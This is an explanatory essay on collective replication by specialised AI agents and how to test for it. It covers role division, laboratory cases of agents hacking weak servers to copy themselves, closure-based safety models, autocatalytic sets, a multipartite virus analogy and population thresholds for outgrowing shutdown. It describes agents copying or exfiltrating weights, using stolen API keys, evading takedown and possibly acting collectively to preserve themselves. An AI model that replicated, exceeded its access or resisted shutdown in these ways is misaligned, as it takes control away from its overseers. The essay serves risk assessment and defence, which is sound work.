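# Collective replication by specialized AI agents, and how to test for it

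## What collective replication is

In collective replication, a group of AI agents produces a new working group that can do the same, although no member of the original group could produce one alone. An AI agent is, roughly, a program, built around a language model, that can carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

For example, a group might consist of four such agents. The compute agent can rent and configure servers but has no money. The money agent earns a steady income from online freelance work but has access to nothing else. The weights agent has permission to read the file containing the model all four run on, but has nowhere to put a copy. The training agent can get a model working on a new machine, and adapt it if necessary, but has neither the machine nor the file. None of the four can copy itself alone. If they cooperate, they can use the income to rent servers,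 copy the file onto them, and start four new agents with the same division of work. If the new four can then start four more, the group has replicated.

No documented case shows specialists doing all of this together, but single agents have copied themselves in laboratories. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), agents broke into deliberately weak servers and set up working copies there. The premise that no agent can replicate alone is therefore false for some models in some settings. It still holds for agents that cannot access their own model's file, such as the Claude and GPT models in that study, and it may hold where agents cannot reach a poorly defended server with suitable hardware.

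### Agents, weights and roles

A language model consists largely of billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. By itself, the model only turns text into more text. The software around it, called a scaffold, gives it tools such as a command line or a web browser, keeps a memory of earlier steps and supplies instructions. In 2023, ARC Evals, the research group now called METR, used "agent" to mean a model combined with a scaffold. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent by its behaviour, as a system that makes plans, performs tasks with many steps and acts on its environment with little or no human oversight. The two definitions cover much the same systems, but how an agent is built matters more for replication, because it determines what a copy has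 to contain.

Air and colleagues list the prompts, the weights and the harness (another word for scaffold). The weights are by far the largest part. In the same study, a model with 27 billion weights ran on one data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and a model with 122 billion ran on two of them. A scaffold is ordinary code and runs almost anywhere.

A role is one of the jobs that replication needs: getting compute, getting money, getting weights, training or setting up models, and keeping them running. A specialist is an agent that can fill some but not all of these roles, because of its skill, tools or access. Two agents on the same model can be different specialists if their scaffolds differ. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional AGI Safety* that a scaffold with built-in knowledge of one field may improve an agent's work in that field but worsen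 it in others.

### When a copy counts

Under the second-generation criterion, replication counts only if the copy can itself make a copy. Researchers do not always apply this criterion. Air and colleagues scored a run as a success once the new copy answered requests. They treated it as a separate, stricter result if the copy then attacked another server and set up a further copy.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, build the criterion into their mathematical model of agent populations. Copying weights, acquiring compute or restarting a system adds to their count only if it results in an additional active system that can help to add more. In a group, a new member therefore only has to contribute to the next attempt, even if it cannot replicate alone.

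The criterion is harder for a group of specialists to meet than it looks, because copying an agent's weights and scaffold reproduces its skills but not its access to accounts and files. A copy of the money agent can do freelance work but may have no account on any freelance platform. A copy of the weights agent has no permission to read the developer's files, although it doesn't need that permission if the weights are already on the new group's machines. A new group that lacks a role it still needs cannot replicate again, however many members it has.

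It is also not always clear where one agent stops and a group begins. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, the agent that broke into the server launched a second agent to do the copying, because a single session would have run out of room for text. Crawley and Tanaka would count such a pair as one unit if it acts as one system. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, offer a more general rule that a group is a collective agent when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts its behaviour. Whether replication is collective depends on whether any member could have done it alone with the skill, tools and access it actually has, not on whether the group counts as one agent. Agents that merely trade services with one another could therefore replicate collectively without being one agent in any interesting sense.

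### What each role must deliver

Getting compute means gaining control of machines with enough memory to run the model, and keeping that control long enough to finish the setup and begin the next round.

The money role has a break-even condition, which Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, write as

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{op}}$$

The left side is the revenue a group can expect over some period, such as a week. The right side is everything it spends in that period, including the costs of running the model, outside tools, servers and storage, payment fees and failed attempts. A group that breaks even can keep running but cannot replicate. Qu and colleagues add that, to replicate, a group's savings must exceed a replication budget, which is enough to buy the machines for the next copy.

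Whether agents can earn this much is uncertain. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues cited a 2.5% success rate on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, but that result dates from 2025 and is a poor guide to later models. Completing a project also doesn't guarantee a profit, and Qu and colleagues found no comprehensive benchmark that measures revenue and running costs together. A group doesn't need money if it steals its compute. No agent in Air and colleagues' experiments paid for anything.

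The weights role requires getting a complete, usable copy of a model's weights onto a machine the group controls. The copy can come from the developer's servers, an earlier leak or a public website.

"Training or setting up models" covers two jobs, and only setting up is always necessary. It involves installing the software that runs the model, connecting the scaffold and checking that the result responds. Copying a model's weights doesn't change them, so the copy has all the original's abilities, and Air and colleagues' copies worked without any training step. The group needs training only if it wants to adapt a model to a job it does badly, build a successor, or create a substitute because it cannot obtain the original weights. Otherwise, the training agent in the illustration only installs models, and a threat assessment that treats skill in training models as necessary will overestimate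 the skill that replication requires.

Keeping models running means paying bills, renewing access and replacing machines that a hosting company shuts down. Qu and colleagues express the target as a race between two rates,

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

so that new working copies appear faster than others disappear.

A human can fill a gap in the team. Agents have no legal identity, which makes ordinary banking difficult for them, so Qu and colleagues expect them to rely on cryptocurrency. A person willing to open an account for them would also solve this problem. Tomašev and colleagues argue that a collective with human helpers still counts as artificial in a weaker sense, as long as the people do narrow tasks and the agents set the objectives and coordinate the work.

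### Three forms of replication

Replication takes different forms depending on where the new group's model comes from. A group may copy the weights it already runs on. If the model is closed (its developer keeps the weights private), somebody has to get the file out, which makes the weights role very hard to fill. Air and colleagues could not test this form on the Claude and GPT models, because agents reach those models through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model that a company runs. The researchers had the agents copy a different, open model instead. A group that got its own weights out would no longer depend on the developer, who cannot switch off a copy on somebody else's machine.

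A group may instead run open weights, which anyone can download, and then it doesn't need a weights agent. Some agents in Air and colleagues' experiments did this without any suggestion from the researchers. They downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although they could have copied them from the host machine. If the original group ran a closed model, new groups using open weights run on a different model, so they are not strictly copies. The new model has to be good enough at every remaining role for replication to continue.

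In the cheapest form, the group copies only its scaffold, including its instructions and memory, and pays a company for access to a model instead of copying the weights. Much of what Qu and colleagues describe works this way: an agent earns money, rents a server, sends its program there and buys model access for the new instance. The group needs no specialised hardware, but it depends on the company that runs the model, which can close the account. Crawley and Tanaka mention a criminal variant in which agents use stolen API keys, the credentials that let a program bill its requests to a customer.

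Definitions differ on whether this last form is replication. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) excludes it by requiring an agent to replicate its weights along with its application code and runtime environment. The second-generation criterion includes it, which seems better, since a group that can multiply on rented models is a problem whether or not any weights have moved. Crawley and Tanaka also count the recruitment of agents that are already running, citing the 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. But recruitment alone enlarges a group without producing a new one.

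### Who is in the group, and who put it together

Specialized agents can all run on one model, as the four in the illustration do. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a training method that rewards copies of one model for their collective result, so that the model learns to assign its own copies to complementary jobs. Across 15 software-engineering environments, training cut the share of building roles by 25.8 percentage points and raised the shares of lead and verification roles by 11.5 and 13.5 points. This work did not concern replication, but it shows a division of labour arising within a single model.

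What "no member could do it alone" means depends on whether the members are copies of one model or different models. Copies have the same underlying skills, so any inability must come from their tools, access, instructions or budget. One copy given all four sets of accounts and permissions may manage the whole job. Each member's safety then depends on how an administrator set the permissions, which can change in an afternoon. Different models may instead lack skills, which are harder to transfer than permissions.

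A group of agents can also succeed where a single agent fails just because it has more members. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that separate runs that share files can finish a project that one isolated run cannot complete within its budget. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) distinguish attacks that rely on the number of agents from attacks that combine different abilities. Either approach could in principle produce collective replication, but only the second involves specialists.

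A person may assemble a group of agents by choosing them and assigning their roles. Or agents that different people deployed for unrelated purposes may find one another, exchange services and end up filling all the roles. Tomašev and colleagues consider the unplanned case more worrying for general capabilities, because the developers of a deliberate system can at least build in safeguards. For replication, it is less clear which case is worse, because a person with bad intentions will not build in safeguards and can supply whatever account or payment the agents lack.

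### Where the idea comes from

Collective replication combines two lines of thought, the older of which concerns capabilities spread over many systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that advanced AI need not be one all-purpose agent. He pictured a growing collection of services, each performing bounded tasks, that together could do everything such an agent could, including developing new services. Drexler thought this arrangement offered better prospects for control, but he warned that coupled services might develop unintended and risky agent-like behaviour, and called for more study of the conditions that would prevent it.

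The other line concerns replication. In 2023 Kinniment, Sato and colleagues introduced the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. A system has this capability to the extent that it can make money, turn money or other resources into computing power, install its own weights and scaffold on new machines while improving itself, and recognise when a strategy fails and switch to another. The list leaves out stealing the weights because the researchers wanted a threshold that would still be informative if the weights had already leaked. The paper mentions training more advanced successors only as something copies might do later. The researchers built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude models and gave them 12 tasks. The agents completed only the easiest, but the researchers cautioned that the tests could not rule out the capability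 in near-future agents. The abilities on the list are close to the roles above, except that a single system must have all of them.

Hammond and colleagues brought the two lines of research closer together in February 2025 with their account of emergent agency. They distinguish emergent capabilities, which only the group has, from emergent goals, which describe the group's behaviour well but not any member's. A termite colony, for example, can build a mound even though a single termite may be unable to. Hammond and colleagues knew of no example among advanced AI agents that posed an obvious risk. Tomašev and colleagues gave a harmless example of a capability that only the group has. One agent gathers market news and company filings, another extracts the figures, another runs the analysis, and a coordinating agent writes a financial report that none of them could have produced alone. If the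 group produced a new set of running agents instead of a report, that would be collective replication. By October 2026, Crawley and Tanaka were modelling how populations of cooperating agents might grow.

### Three questions for the evidence

Collective replication raises the questions of whether a group of agents can do what its members cannot do alone, whether it would, and whether anyone would notice. Research on loss of control usually separates capability from propensity, the tendency to use that capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists uncertainty about how both will develop among the main gaps in the evidence.

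Evidence about the ability to replicate is limited even for single agents. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for autonomous replication "speculative" because the two relevant studies pointed in opposite directions. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of replication. It also predates the models that Air and colleagues saw copy themselves in 2026. For a group of specialists to replicate, their roles must also fit together, which tests of single agents do not measure.

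The question of propensity differs for each kind of group. Air and colleagues told their agents to replicate, so their success rates don't measure whether agents would do so on their own initiative. When a person assembles the group, that person supplies the motive, and the open question is whether the agents refuse. An unprompted group needs some other reason to replicate. Hammond and colleagues suggest that agents that come to rely on each other for their tasks might act collectively to preserve themselves, even if no single agent would. They present this as a possibility, not as something anyone has observed.

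Detection may be the hardest of the three. Tomašev and colleagues expect that general intelligence spread over a network would have no clear moment of arrival, and propose watching for groups that routinely solve tasks no member can solve alone. A replicating group would be similarly hard to detect, because renting a server, taking freelance work, downloading a model and installing it are all ordinary activities, and the companies that could observe them often see only one step each.

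## Why agents that are safe apart can be unsafe together

A group of agents can be unsafe even if every agent in it passes a safety test. This happens when a harmful outcome needs several inputs and different agents hold them. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026) proves this with only three capabilities and one rule. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, calls such failures composition-induced, which distinguishes them from weaknesses that a single agent would have anyway.

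The mathematical proof shows that specialists could in principle be safe alone and dangerous together, but it provides no evidence about what existing agents can do.

### Capabilities, rules and closure

In Spera's model, a group either has or lacks each capability, such as an income or permission to read a file. A rule has one or more capabilities as inputs and a capability as an output. It applies only when the group has all the inputs. The group then gains the output, which may be an input to another rule.

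To find everything a group can reach, an analyst starts with the capabilities it has, fires every rule whose inputs are present, adds the outputs and repeats until nothing new appears. The result is the closure of the starting set $A$, written $\mathrm{cl}(A)$. Each round must add at least one capability, so the process always ends. If the analyst has marked some capabilities as forbidden and $F$ is the set of them, then $A$ is safe when its closure contains none:

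$$\mathrm{cl}(A) \cap F = \varnothing$$

Now take three capabilities, $u_1$, $u_2$ and $f$, where $f$ is forbidden and the only rule turns $u_1$ and $u_2$ together into $f$. Then

$$\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\}, \qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_2\}) = \{u_2\}, \qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_1,u_2\}) = \{u_1,u_2,f\}$$

An agent with only $u_1$ or only $u_2$ is safe, but the two agents together are unsafe. Spera calls this the non-compositionality of safety. It arises only because the rule has two inputs. If every rule had one input, a group could reach only what some member could reach alone, and testing the members one by one would be enough.

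The counterexample isn't specific to AI. *Capability Safety as Datalog* shows that the model is equivalent to a simple form of Datalog, an established language for deriving facts from a database, and that any system with a rule needing two inputs at once behaves the same way. The theorem establishes that safe members don't guarantee a safe group, but not how often safe members form an unsafe one. Spera reports that 42.6% of 900 recorded sessions of agents using tools included a result that needed several inputs jointly, which suggests that such rules are common in ordinary work. However, Spera's papers are inconsistent about whether the sessions came from a telecoms company or from public benchmarks, and none of the sessions involved replication.

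### The four roles worked through

The four agents in the earlier illustration each start with one capability: renting skill, an income, access to the model's file or set-up skill. Three rules connect them:

- Renting skill and income together give the group a server.
- A server and access to the file together give it a copy of the weights on that server.
- That copy and set-up skill together give it a new running model, which is the forbidden capability.

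| Pooled starting capabilities | What the rules add | New running model? |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the four | Nothing | No |
| Renting, income | Server | No |
| Renting, income, set-up | Server | No |
| Renting, income, file access | Server, copy of the weights | No |
| Income, file access, set-up | Nothing | No |
| All four | Server, copy of the weights, running model | Yes |

The full set of four is a minimal unsafe set: it is unsafe, but losing any one capability makes it safe. Under Spera's coalition criterion, a group is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities contain a minimal unsafe set. If a pool is unsafe, an analyst can remove unneeded capabilities until removing any other would make it safe, which leaves a minimal unsafe set. Conversely, any pool that contains a minimal unsafe set is unsafe, because adding capabilities to an unsafe set never makes it safe in this model.

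Two agents can divide the four capabilities in seven ways, and in each case both agents are safe alone but unsafe together. A forbidden result that needs $k$ inputs allows $2^{k-1}-1$ such divisions, a count that appears in *Safety as Computation* (Spera, 2026). An inspector who knows that one pair is dangerous has therefore learned little about the other pairs.

Groups that start partway along the chain have their own minimal unsafe sets. A group that already controls a server needs only file access and set-up skill, and one whose server already holds a leaked copy of the weights needs only set-up skill. To make a group safe, a defender has to break every minimal unsafe set in its pool. Guarding the developer's file breaks the two sets that require file access, but not the one that starts with a leaked copy. Withholding set-up skill would break all three, but this is hardly practical because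 installing software is such an ordinary skill.

The rules also depend on what the analyst wants to forbid. If that includes running a new model on open weights, agents need only a server and the skill to set it up, and three specialists can do what previously took four.

### What the model leaves out

These results assume that an agent that gains a capability keeps it within one planning period, as Spera states in *Safety as Computation*. This is reasonable for skills. If a company revokes an agent's access, an analyst can delete that capability and compute the closure again. Money and compute are harder to represent because they run out with use. Suppose a group earns 1,000 dollars a month, spends 500 on running costs and needs 800 for a second set of servers. It can afford either expense but not both. The closure still contains both a running group and a new set of servers, so the model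 overestimates the danger in this respect.

The model also cannot represent a member that makes a group safer, such as an agent that watches the others and cuts off their access. In the model, adding capabilities never makes a group less dangerous.

The analyst also has to know all the rules, and missing one can lead to the opposite error, where a dangerous group looks safe. Spera tried learning rules from records of people booking hotels, restaurants and trains. The method kept a rule only if its output followed in at least 75% of the recorded cases where all its inputs were present. It found 34 rules connecting 43 capabilities, and 25 of them needed two or more inputs. Booking a hotel, for example, needed five.

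This method works for hotels because people book them constantly. There is no comparable record of specialists replicating, so the method has nothing to learn those rules from. It would also discard a route that succeeded once in 50 attempts, even though agents that can keep trying would need only one success.

Real capabilities are a matter of degree too. If each of the three steps in the replication example independently worked 80% of the time, the whole chain would work about 51% of the time. Spera lists as an open problem how to calculate this rate when the steps' failures are linked.

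Finally, the coalition criterion assumes that agents pool their capabilities automatically. Real agents have to find one another, understand what the others can provide and be willing to provide it. A proof about a group's capabilities also doesn't establish whether the group acts towards a common goal. Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate group goals with a standard design from reinforcement learning, in which an actor chooses the actions that a critic scores highest. The critic only learns to predict rewards accurately. Together they behave like a single agent that aims at the reward, although neither component does so alone.

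### Why adding one capability at a time can miss the danger

Spera's *Safety as Computation* wrongly claims that the gains from adding capabilities diminish, so that a capability never adds more to a set than it would have added to a smaller part of that set. This property is called submodularity. The error matters for testing because, if the property held, a tester could search for powerful combinations by repeatedly adding whichever capability brought the largest immediate gain. This "greedy" search would always achieve at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best gain possible with the same number of additions.

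The three-capability example disproves the claim. Let $g(B)$ be the number of capabilities in the closure of $B$, starting from nothing. Then

$$g(\{u_1\}) = 1, \qquad g(\{u_2\}) = 1, \qquad g(\{u_1,u_2\}) = 3$$

If gains were diminishing, the two inputs together could add at most 2. They add 3 because including the second input also adds the forbidden output.

The effect is larger in the replication example. Adding the skill of renting a server to a group with no other capabilities gives it only that skill. A group that already has an income, file access and set-up skill gains four capabilities: the renting skill, the server, the copy of the weights and the running model. A tester who grants permissions one at a time may therefore see almost no change until the last one.

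A greedy search may not even get that far. Suppose a tester can add three capabilities. Three of the candidates unlock nothing individually but together unlock 100 others, while three unrelated candidates each unlock one. The search will choose the unrelated three because each brings an immediate gain of 2, and it will finish with 6 capabilities instead of the 103 that the dangerous three would have given. Spera's proposed audit has a related weakness. It lists "near misses", single capabilities that would complete a rule, so if a rule lacks two inputs, neither appears on the list.

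None of this affects the non-compositionality theorem or the coalition criterion. When the group and the rules are known, an analyst can pool all the capabilities at once and compute the closure quickly, so closure is still worth considering as an audit method.

Checking whether a particular set is minimal unsafe is also quick. It follows from the definition that this only requires computing the closure of the set, then computing it again with each capability removed in turn. *Capability Safety as Datalog* nevertheless classes the problem as coNP-complete, which would mean that it probably has no fast solution. Listing all the minimal unsafe sets can take very long because there can be so many. If a dangerous result needs five inputs and each has ten interchangeable sources, there are 100,000 such sets.

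### From one running copy to replication

The closure in the example ends with a new running model, but this isn't yet replication under the second-generation criterion. Closure shows only whether a capability ever appears, not whether the new group has everything it needs to repeat the process. For a group to replicate, the process has to renew every role it depends on.

Research on the origin of life has a precise version of this requirement. In 1971 the biologist Stuart Kauffman introduced the idea of a collectively autocatalytic set, a network of chemical reactions in which no molecule need make itself but the network as a whole makes all its members. Wim Hordijk and Mike Steel later developed the mathematics, which Hordijk (2023), in *A Concise and Formal Definition of RAF Sets and the RAF Algorithm*, summarises. The definition relies on catalysts, molecules that speed up a reaction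 without being used up, and on a food set, the molecules that the environment supplies. A collection of reactions is an autocatalytic set if every reaction in it meets two conditions:

- The closure of the food set contains all the reaction's ingredients.
- The closure of the food set contains at least one catalyst for the reaction.

Closure means the same as in Spera's model, with reactions in place of rules. For this step, reactions can occur without their catalysts.

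In Hordijk's smallest example, molecule $p_1$ catalyses the reaction that makes $p_2$, and $p_2$ catalyses the reaction that makes $p_1$. Neither molecule catalyses its own production.

The algorithm for finding such sets starts with every reaction in the network and computes the closure of the food set. It then deletes each reaction that lacks an ingredient or an available catalyst, recomputes the closure, and repeats until it has no more reactions to delete. The reactions that remain are the network's largest autocatalytic set. If none remain, the network has no such set. Hordijk's example begins with six reactions. One has no catalyst, so the algorithm deletes it. That reaction was the only source of another reaction's catalyst, so the algorithm deletes that one too. The remaining four form an autocatalytic set.

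The same procedure shows what a group of agents has to renew. In this analogy, agents and weights are catalysts, because a group can use them without using them up. The food set is whatever the outside world provides, such as servers for rent, paying customers and free software. The reactions are earning money, renting servers, copying the weights and starting new agents. Suppose each new group needs its own account on a freelance platform and no agent can open one. The algorithm deletes earning money, then renting servers, which depends on the money, and then the other two reactions. The original group might still produce one running copy with the account it already has, but that copy could not produce another. If a person opens accounts whenever the agents ask, accounts become part of the food set and the algorithm keeps all four reactions.

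The algorithm is fast even for large networks. However, *Minimal autocatalytic networks* (2012) proves that finding the smallest autocatalytic set is NP-hard, so no fast method is likely to work in every case. If the analogy holds, an analyst could quickly tell whether a collection of agents contains a self-renewing group, but might struggle to find the smallest such group.

In Hordijk's example, $p_1$ and $p_2$ each need the other as a catalyst, so one of them must first form without one. The chemical definition permits this, and such reactions do occasionally happen, though more slowly. After that, according to *Autocatalytic sets in polymer networks with variable catalysis distributions* (2016), the set can in principle grow exponentially. AI systems cannot rely on such a start, because a model's weights do not form by chance. Somebody has to build the first group, or existing agents have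 to acquire the missing roles, and the algorithm cannot determine whether either will happen.

The definition also ignores quantities, which brings back the problem of money and compute. A different approach, stoichiometric autocatalysis, keeps track of how much each reaction uses and produces. It requires that the reactions can run at rates that increase the amount of every substance in the set. If $S$ is a table of the net amount of each substance that each reaction produces, and $v$ lists the rates of the reactions, the condition is

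$$Sv > 0 \quad \text{for some } v > 0$$

*Bridging two theoretical frameworks of autocatalysis* (Golnik, Gatter and colleagues, 2026) connects the two approaches by proving that every autocatalytic set that needs an uncatalysed first step contains a part that meets this stricter condition. That part may exclude some of the set's substances, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a surplus of everything. A group of agents could likewise accumulate copies of its weights while its money ran out. Even a surplus in every role wouldn't establish whether new groups appear faster than they are shut down.

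### A virus that works across cells

At least one natural replicator divides its work among separate units. Faba bean necrotic stunt virus, which infects bean plants, has eight pieces of DNA and packs each one into a separate particle. Few cells would be likely to receive all eight, which was puzzling because virologists had long assumed that a virus can reproduce only in a cell that contains its whole genome.

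In *A multicellular way of life for a multipartite virus*, Sicard, Pirolles and colleagues (2019) tested the assumption by marking pieces of the viral DNA with red and green fluorescent probes. They examined seven of the 28 possible pairs and found that the two pieces were usually in different cells. To check that the probes weren't just missing small amounts of DNA, they also compared how brightly the two colours glowed in each cell. The correlation between the two was 0.90 to 0.99 when both probes targeted the same piece. When one probe targeted the piece needed for copying DNA and the other targeted the piece needed for the virus's protein coat, none of ten plants showed a significant positive correlation.

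The virus can still reproduce because infected cells share the products of its genes. Among cells containing the coat piece, only about 40% also contained the copying piece, but nearly 85% contained the protein made from it. Sicard and colleagues concluded that either the protein or the genetic message for making it moves between cells, so each cell doesn't need all the genes. Similarly, a training agent doesn't need an income if another agent pays for the server. Someone who examined one cell at a time would usually find an incomplete virus and could wrongly conclude that it couldn't reproduce.

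Infecting a new plant is harder, because all eight functions have to become available there. Sicard and colleagues left open how the virus does this. *Aspects of the lifestyle of multipartite viruses* describes later research that found the pieces can reach a new host at different times. A group of agents might also assemble its successor gradually, with no single transfer containing everything needed for replication.

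The virus shows that a replicator can split its essential functions between units that are incomplete on their own. But it is weak evidence of how likely AI agents are to do the same, because natural selection has adapted the virus's pieces to one another, and the plant provides the machinery and materials they need. The virus also infects only phloem, the tissue that carries sugars through a plant, where cells exchange material easily. Sicard and colleagues did not know whether the arrangement would work in tissues where cells are less connected. To combine their roles, agents need shared files, messages or accounts, which somebody must give them or they must set up themselves. A company that controls those channels can monitor or close them.

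## When a replicating group grows and when it dies out

A group that can produce a working successor may still die out if people shut its members down faster than it adds new ones. Crawley and Tanaka model this process and find that, when agents cooperate, the outcome can depend on how many there are. A population below a certain size, called the critical population, shrinks, while a larger population of the same agents in the same conditions grows. This is a theoretical prediction, and nobody has yet observed a population of agents growing in this way.

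### Additions, losses and the break-even rate

The model counts units, the active systems that can help to add more. In each period, of length $\tau$, the units try to add to their number. The outcome depends on three quantities:

- $p$ is the probability that an attempt succeeds.
- $\kappa$ is the number of new units that a success adds per existing unit.
- $\mu$ is the fraction of units that the population loses in the period, for example because a hosting company shuts them down.

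The expected growth per unit is then

$$\frac{\kappa p-\mu}{\tau}$$

This is positive only when $p$ exceeds the break-even success rate, $p_{\text{crit}}=\mu/\kappa$. Suppose a success adds one unit for every two that exist, so $\kappa=0.5$, and the population loses a tenth of its units each period, so $\mu=0.1$. The population then grows only if more than a fifth of its attempts succeed. If $\kappa$ were no larger than $\mu$, the population could not grow even if every attempt succeeded.

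When agents work independently, their population grows only if their skill exceeds a critical level. There is no critical population size, because an agent that succeeds 10% of the time does so whether it has ten neighbours or 10,000. With the numbers above, 10,000 such agents would gain 500 units in a period and lose 1,000, and ten agents would shrink at the same rate on average.

### How cooperation creates a threshold

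If agents cooperate, $p$ can rise with the number of agents, $N$. To work out how quickly, Crawley and Tanaka treat an attempt as a search through a tree of possible steps. If each step offers $B$ options, searching one level deeper takes about $B$ times as much work. They assume that each extra level multiplies the chance of failure by the same factor, $e^{-\rho}$. Multiplying the work by $B$ therefore multiplies the chance of failure by $e^{-\rho}$, so the chance of failure falls as a power of the work, with exponent $\beta=\rho/\ln B$, the collaboration gain.

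The remaining assumption is that agents search different branches and share what they find, so that useful work grows in proportion to their number. Let $f_{\text{ref}}$ be the chance of failure that a laboratory measures in a test population of $N_{\text{ref}}$ agents. A population of $N$ agents then fails with probability

$$f(N)=f_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{N_{\text{ref}}}{N}\right)^{\beta}$$

The critical population is the size at which the chance of failure has fallen to its break-even level, $f_{\text{crit}}=1-p_{\text{crit}}$. Rearranging the equation for that size gives

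$$N_{\text{crit}}=N_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{f_{\text{ref}}}{f_{\text{crit}}}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In Crawley and Tanaka's worked example, a laboratory tests 16 agents, which succeed 10% of the time. The break-even rate is 20%, so the two chances of failure are 0.9 and 0.8, and the collaboration gain is 0.035:

$$N_{\text{crit}}=16\times\left(\frac{0.9}{0.8}\right)^{1/0.035}\approx 463$$

The laboratory would have little warning. With this gain, doubling the population cuts the chance of failure by only about 2.4%, so 32 agents would succeed about 12% of the time and their population would still shrink. But it takes fewer than five doublings to get from 16 agents to 463. Above that size, growth is self-reinforcing because each new unit raises the success rate of the next attempt. In the model, this continues until resources run short.

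Ecologists call this pattern a strong Allee effect, after the zoologist Warder Clyde Allee, who found in the 1930s that goldfish survive better in larger groups. African wild dogs, which raise their young cooperatively, also need a minimum group size. However, it is hard to show that such an effect determines whether a whole population survives. By 2013, biologists had found Allee effects on parts of individual fitness in cooperative breeders, but had not confirmed that any population had gone extinct because of one, according to a review by Angulo, Rasmussen and colleagues, *Do social groups prevent Allee effect related extinctions?* Likewise, evidence that agents do better in larger teams would not establish that a population of them has a threshold.

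### How much the threshold depends on the assumptions

The result that large populations grow depends on how useful work increases with the number of agents. If duplicated searches and time spent coordinating make work grow only as $N^{0.72}$, the critical population in the example rises from 463 to about 1,714. If agents can instead build on one another's discoveries, work might grow almost as $N^2$, and the same formula gives about 86. These adjustments apply only to a collaboration gain derived from theory, because a gain measured from the success rates of differently sized groups already includes any duplication or reuse.

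Work might also level off, for instance if every result has to pass through one coordinator. Crawley and Tanaka model a case in which this starts to matter at around 1,500 agents. The critical population is then about 550, but the success rate never rises above roughly 23%, however many agents join. If the collaboration gain is 0.0259 or less, the success rate never exceeds the break-even rate and every population declines.

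In the last variant, congestion becomes so bad that adding agents reduces the total work. The population grows only between about 761 and 2,610 agents. Larger populations shrink, so one that passed the lower threshold would tend to settle near the upper one. Success peaks only slightly above 20%, so a small deterioration would remove the growth range entirely. But congestion is an unreliable defense, because surplus agents could avoid it by standing idle or forming separate teams. Total work would then level off instead of falling.

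Modest changes to the inputs can matter even more than the form of the work curve. The illustrative calculations below use the original formula and change one input at a time.

| Change to the worked example | Critical population |
|---|---|
| No change | 463 |
| The 16 agents succeed 15% of the time instead of 10% | about 90 |
| Losses rise by half, so the break-even rate is 30% | about 21,000 |
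| Collaboration gain of 0.025 instead of 0.035 | about 1,780 |
| Collaboration gain of 0.069 instead of 0.035 | about 88 |

A slightly more capable model can therefore cut the threshold to a fifth, and faster shutdowns can raise it far beyond reach. Crawley and Tanaka want developers to re-estimate the threshold for each new generation of models, and to increase deployed populations gradually while measuring how capability scales.

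The two collaboration gains in the table are the lowest and highest that Crawley and Tanaka obtained from SEC-Bench Pro, a benchmark in which agents write working exploits for known software vulnerabilities. They used results OpenAI had published for groups of one, four and 16 agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, and fitted a separate curve for each of five reasoning-effort settings. The fitted gains were much higher on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, where they ranged from 0.113 to 0.328.

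These fits do not locate a real threshold. Each relies on only three group sizes, and many other curves would pass close to the same points but give very different values at 500 agents. OpenAI reported neither the number of trials nor the standard errors. Neither benchmark requires agents to set up another working agent, so even a precise fit would describe a different task. Crawley and Tanaka use the results only to check that their formula is consistent with them. They also note a large gap between testing and use, since OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published multi-agent results on cybersecurity stop at 16 agents.

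The rates of addition and loss are just as uncertain. EleutherAI's *dynamical models of ai governability*, which models competition between cooperative and uncooperative AI systems, calls for estimates of the "reproduction numbers" of uncooperative behaviour through several channels, including autonomous replication. Without them, the figure of 463 illustrates how the model behaves and should not serve as a safety limit.

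### Average growth and typical growth

The equations track expected numbers, which can be misleading when the whole population succeeds or fails together. *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability* examines such populations, in which every period is either good or bad for everyone.

With $\kappa=0.5$ and $\mu=0.1$, a joint success multiplies the population by 1.4 and a failure multiplies it by 0.9. At the critical population, one attempt in five succeeds and the average multiplier is 1. But five periods with one success and four failures multiply the population by $1.4\times0.9^4\approx0.92$. A typical population therefore shrinks, while a few lucky ones keep the average up. A typical population would break even only at a success rate of about 24%, which the formula in the worked example reaches at roughly 1,890 agents, compared with 463 at the critical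 population.

This doesn't make 463 agents safe, because a lucky run could carry a smaller population over the threshold. The timing of good and bad periods matters too. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) gives an example in which a random shock is equally likely to double or halve a population's reproduction in each generation. The population has an even chance of at least tripling within two generations if the first shock persists, but no chance if good and bad shocks alternate. Predicting an outbreak therefore requires knowing whether defenders' failures come in succession, as well as how often defenders succeed on average.

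### Why the number of agents is not enough

The main limitation for specialized agents is that Crawley and Tanaka hold the mix of agents fixed and do not represent roles. A population of 500 has the same mix as one of 16, and the model uses a single success rate for both.

This can make a group look more dangerous than it is. Suppose replication requires money and none of the 16 tested agents can obtain it, so their success rate is zero. With the other inputs unchanged, the formula still predicts that about 9,400 agents would break even. But if the added agents can't obtain money either, a group of any size will fail to replicate.

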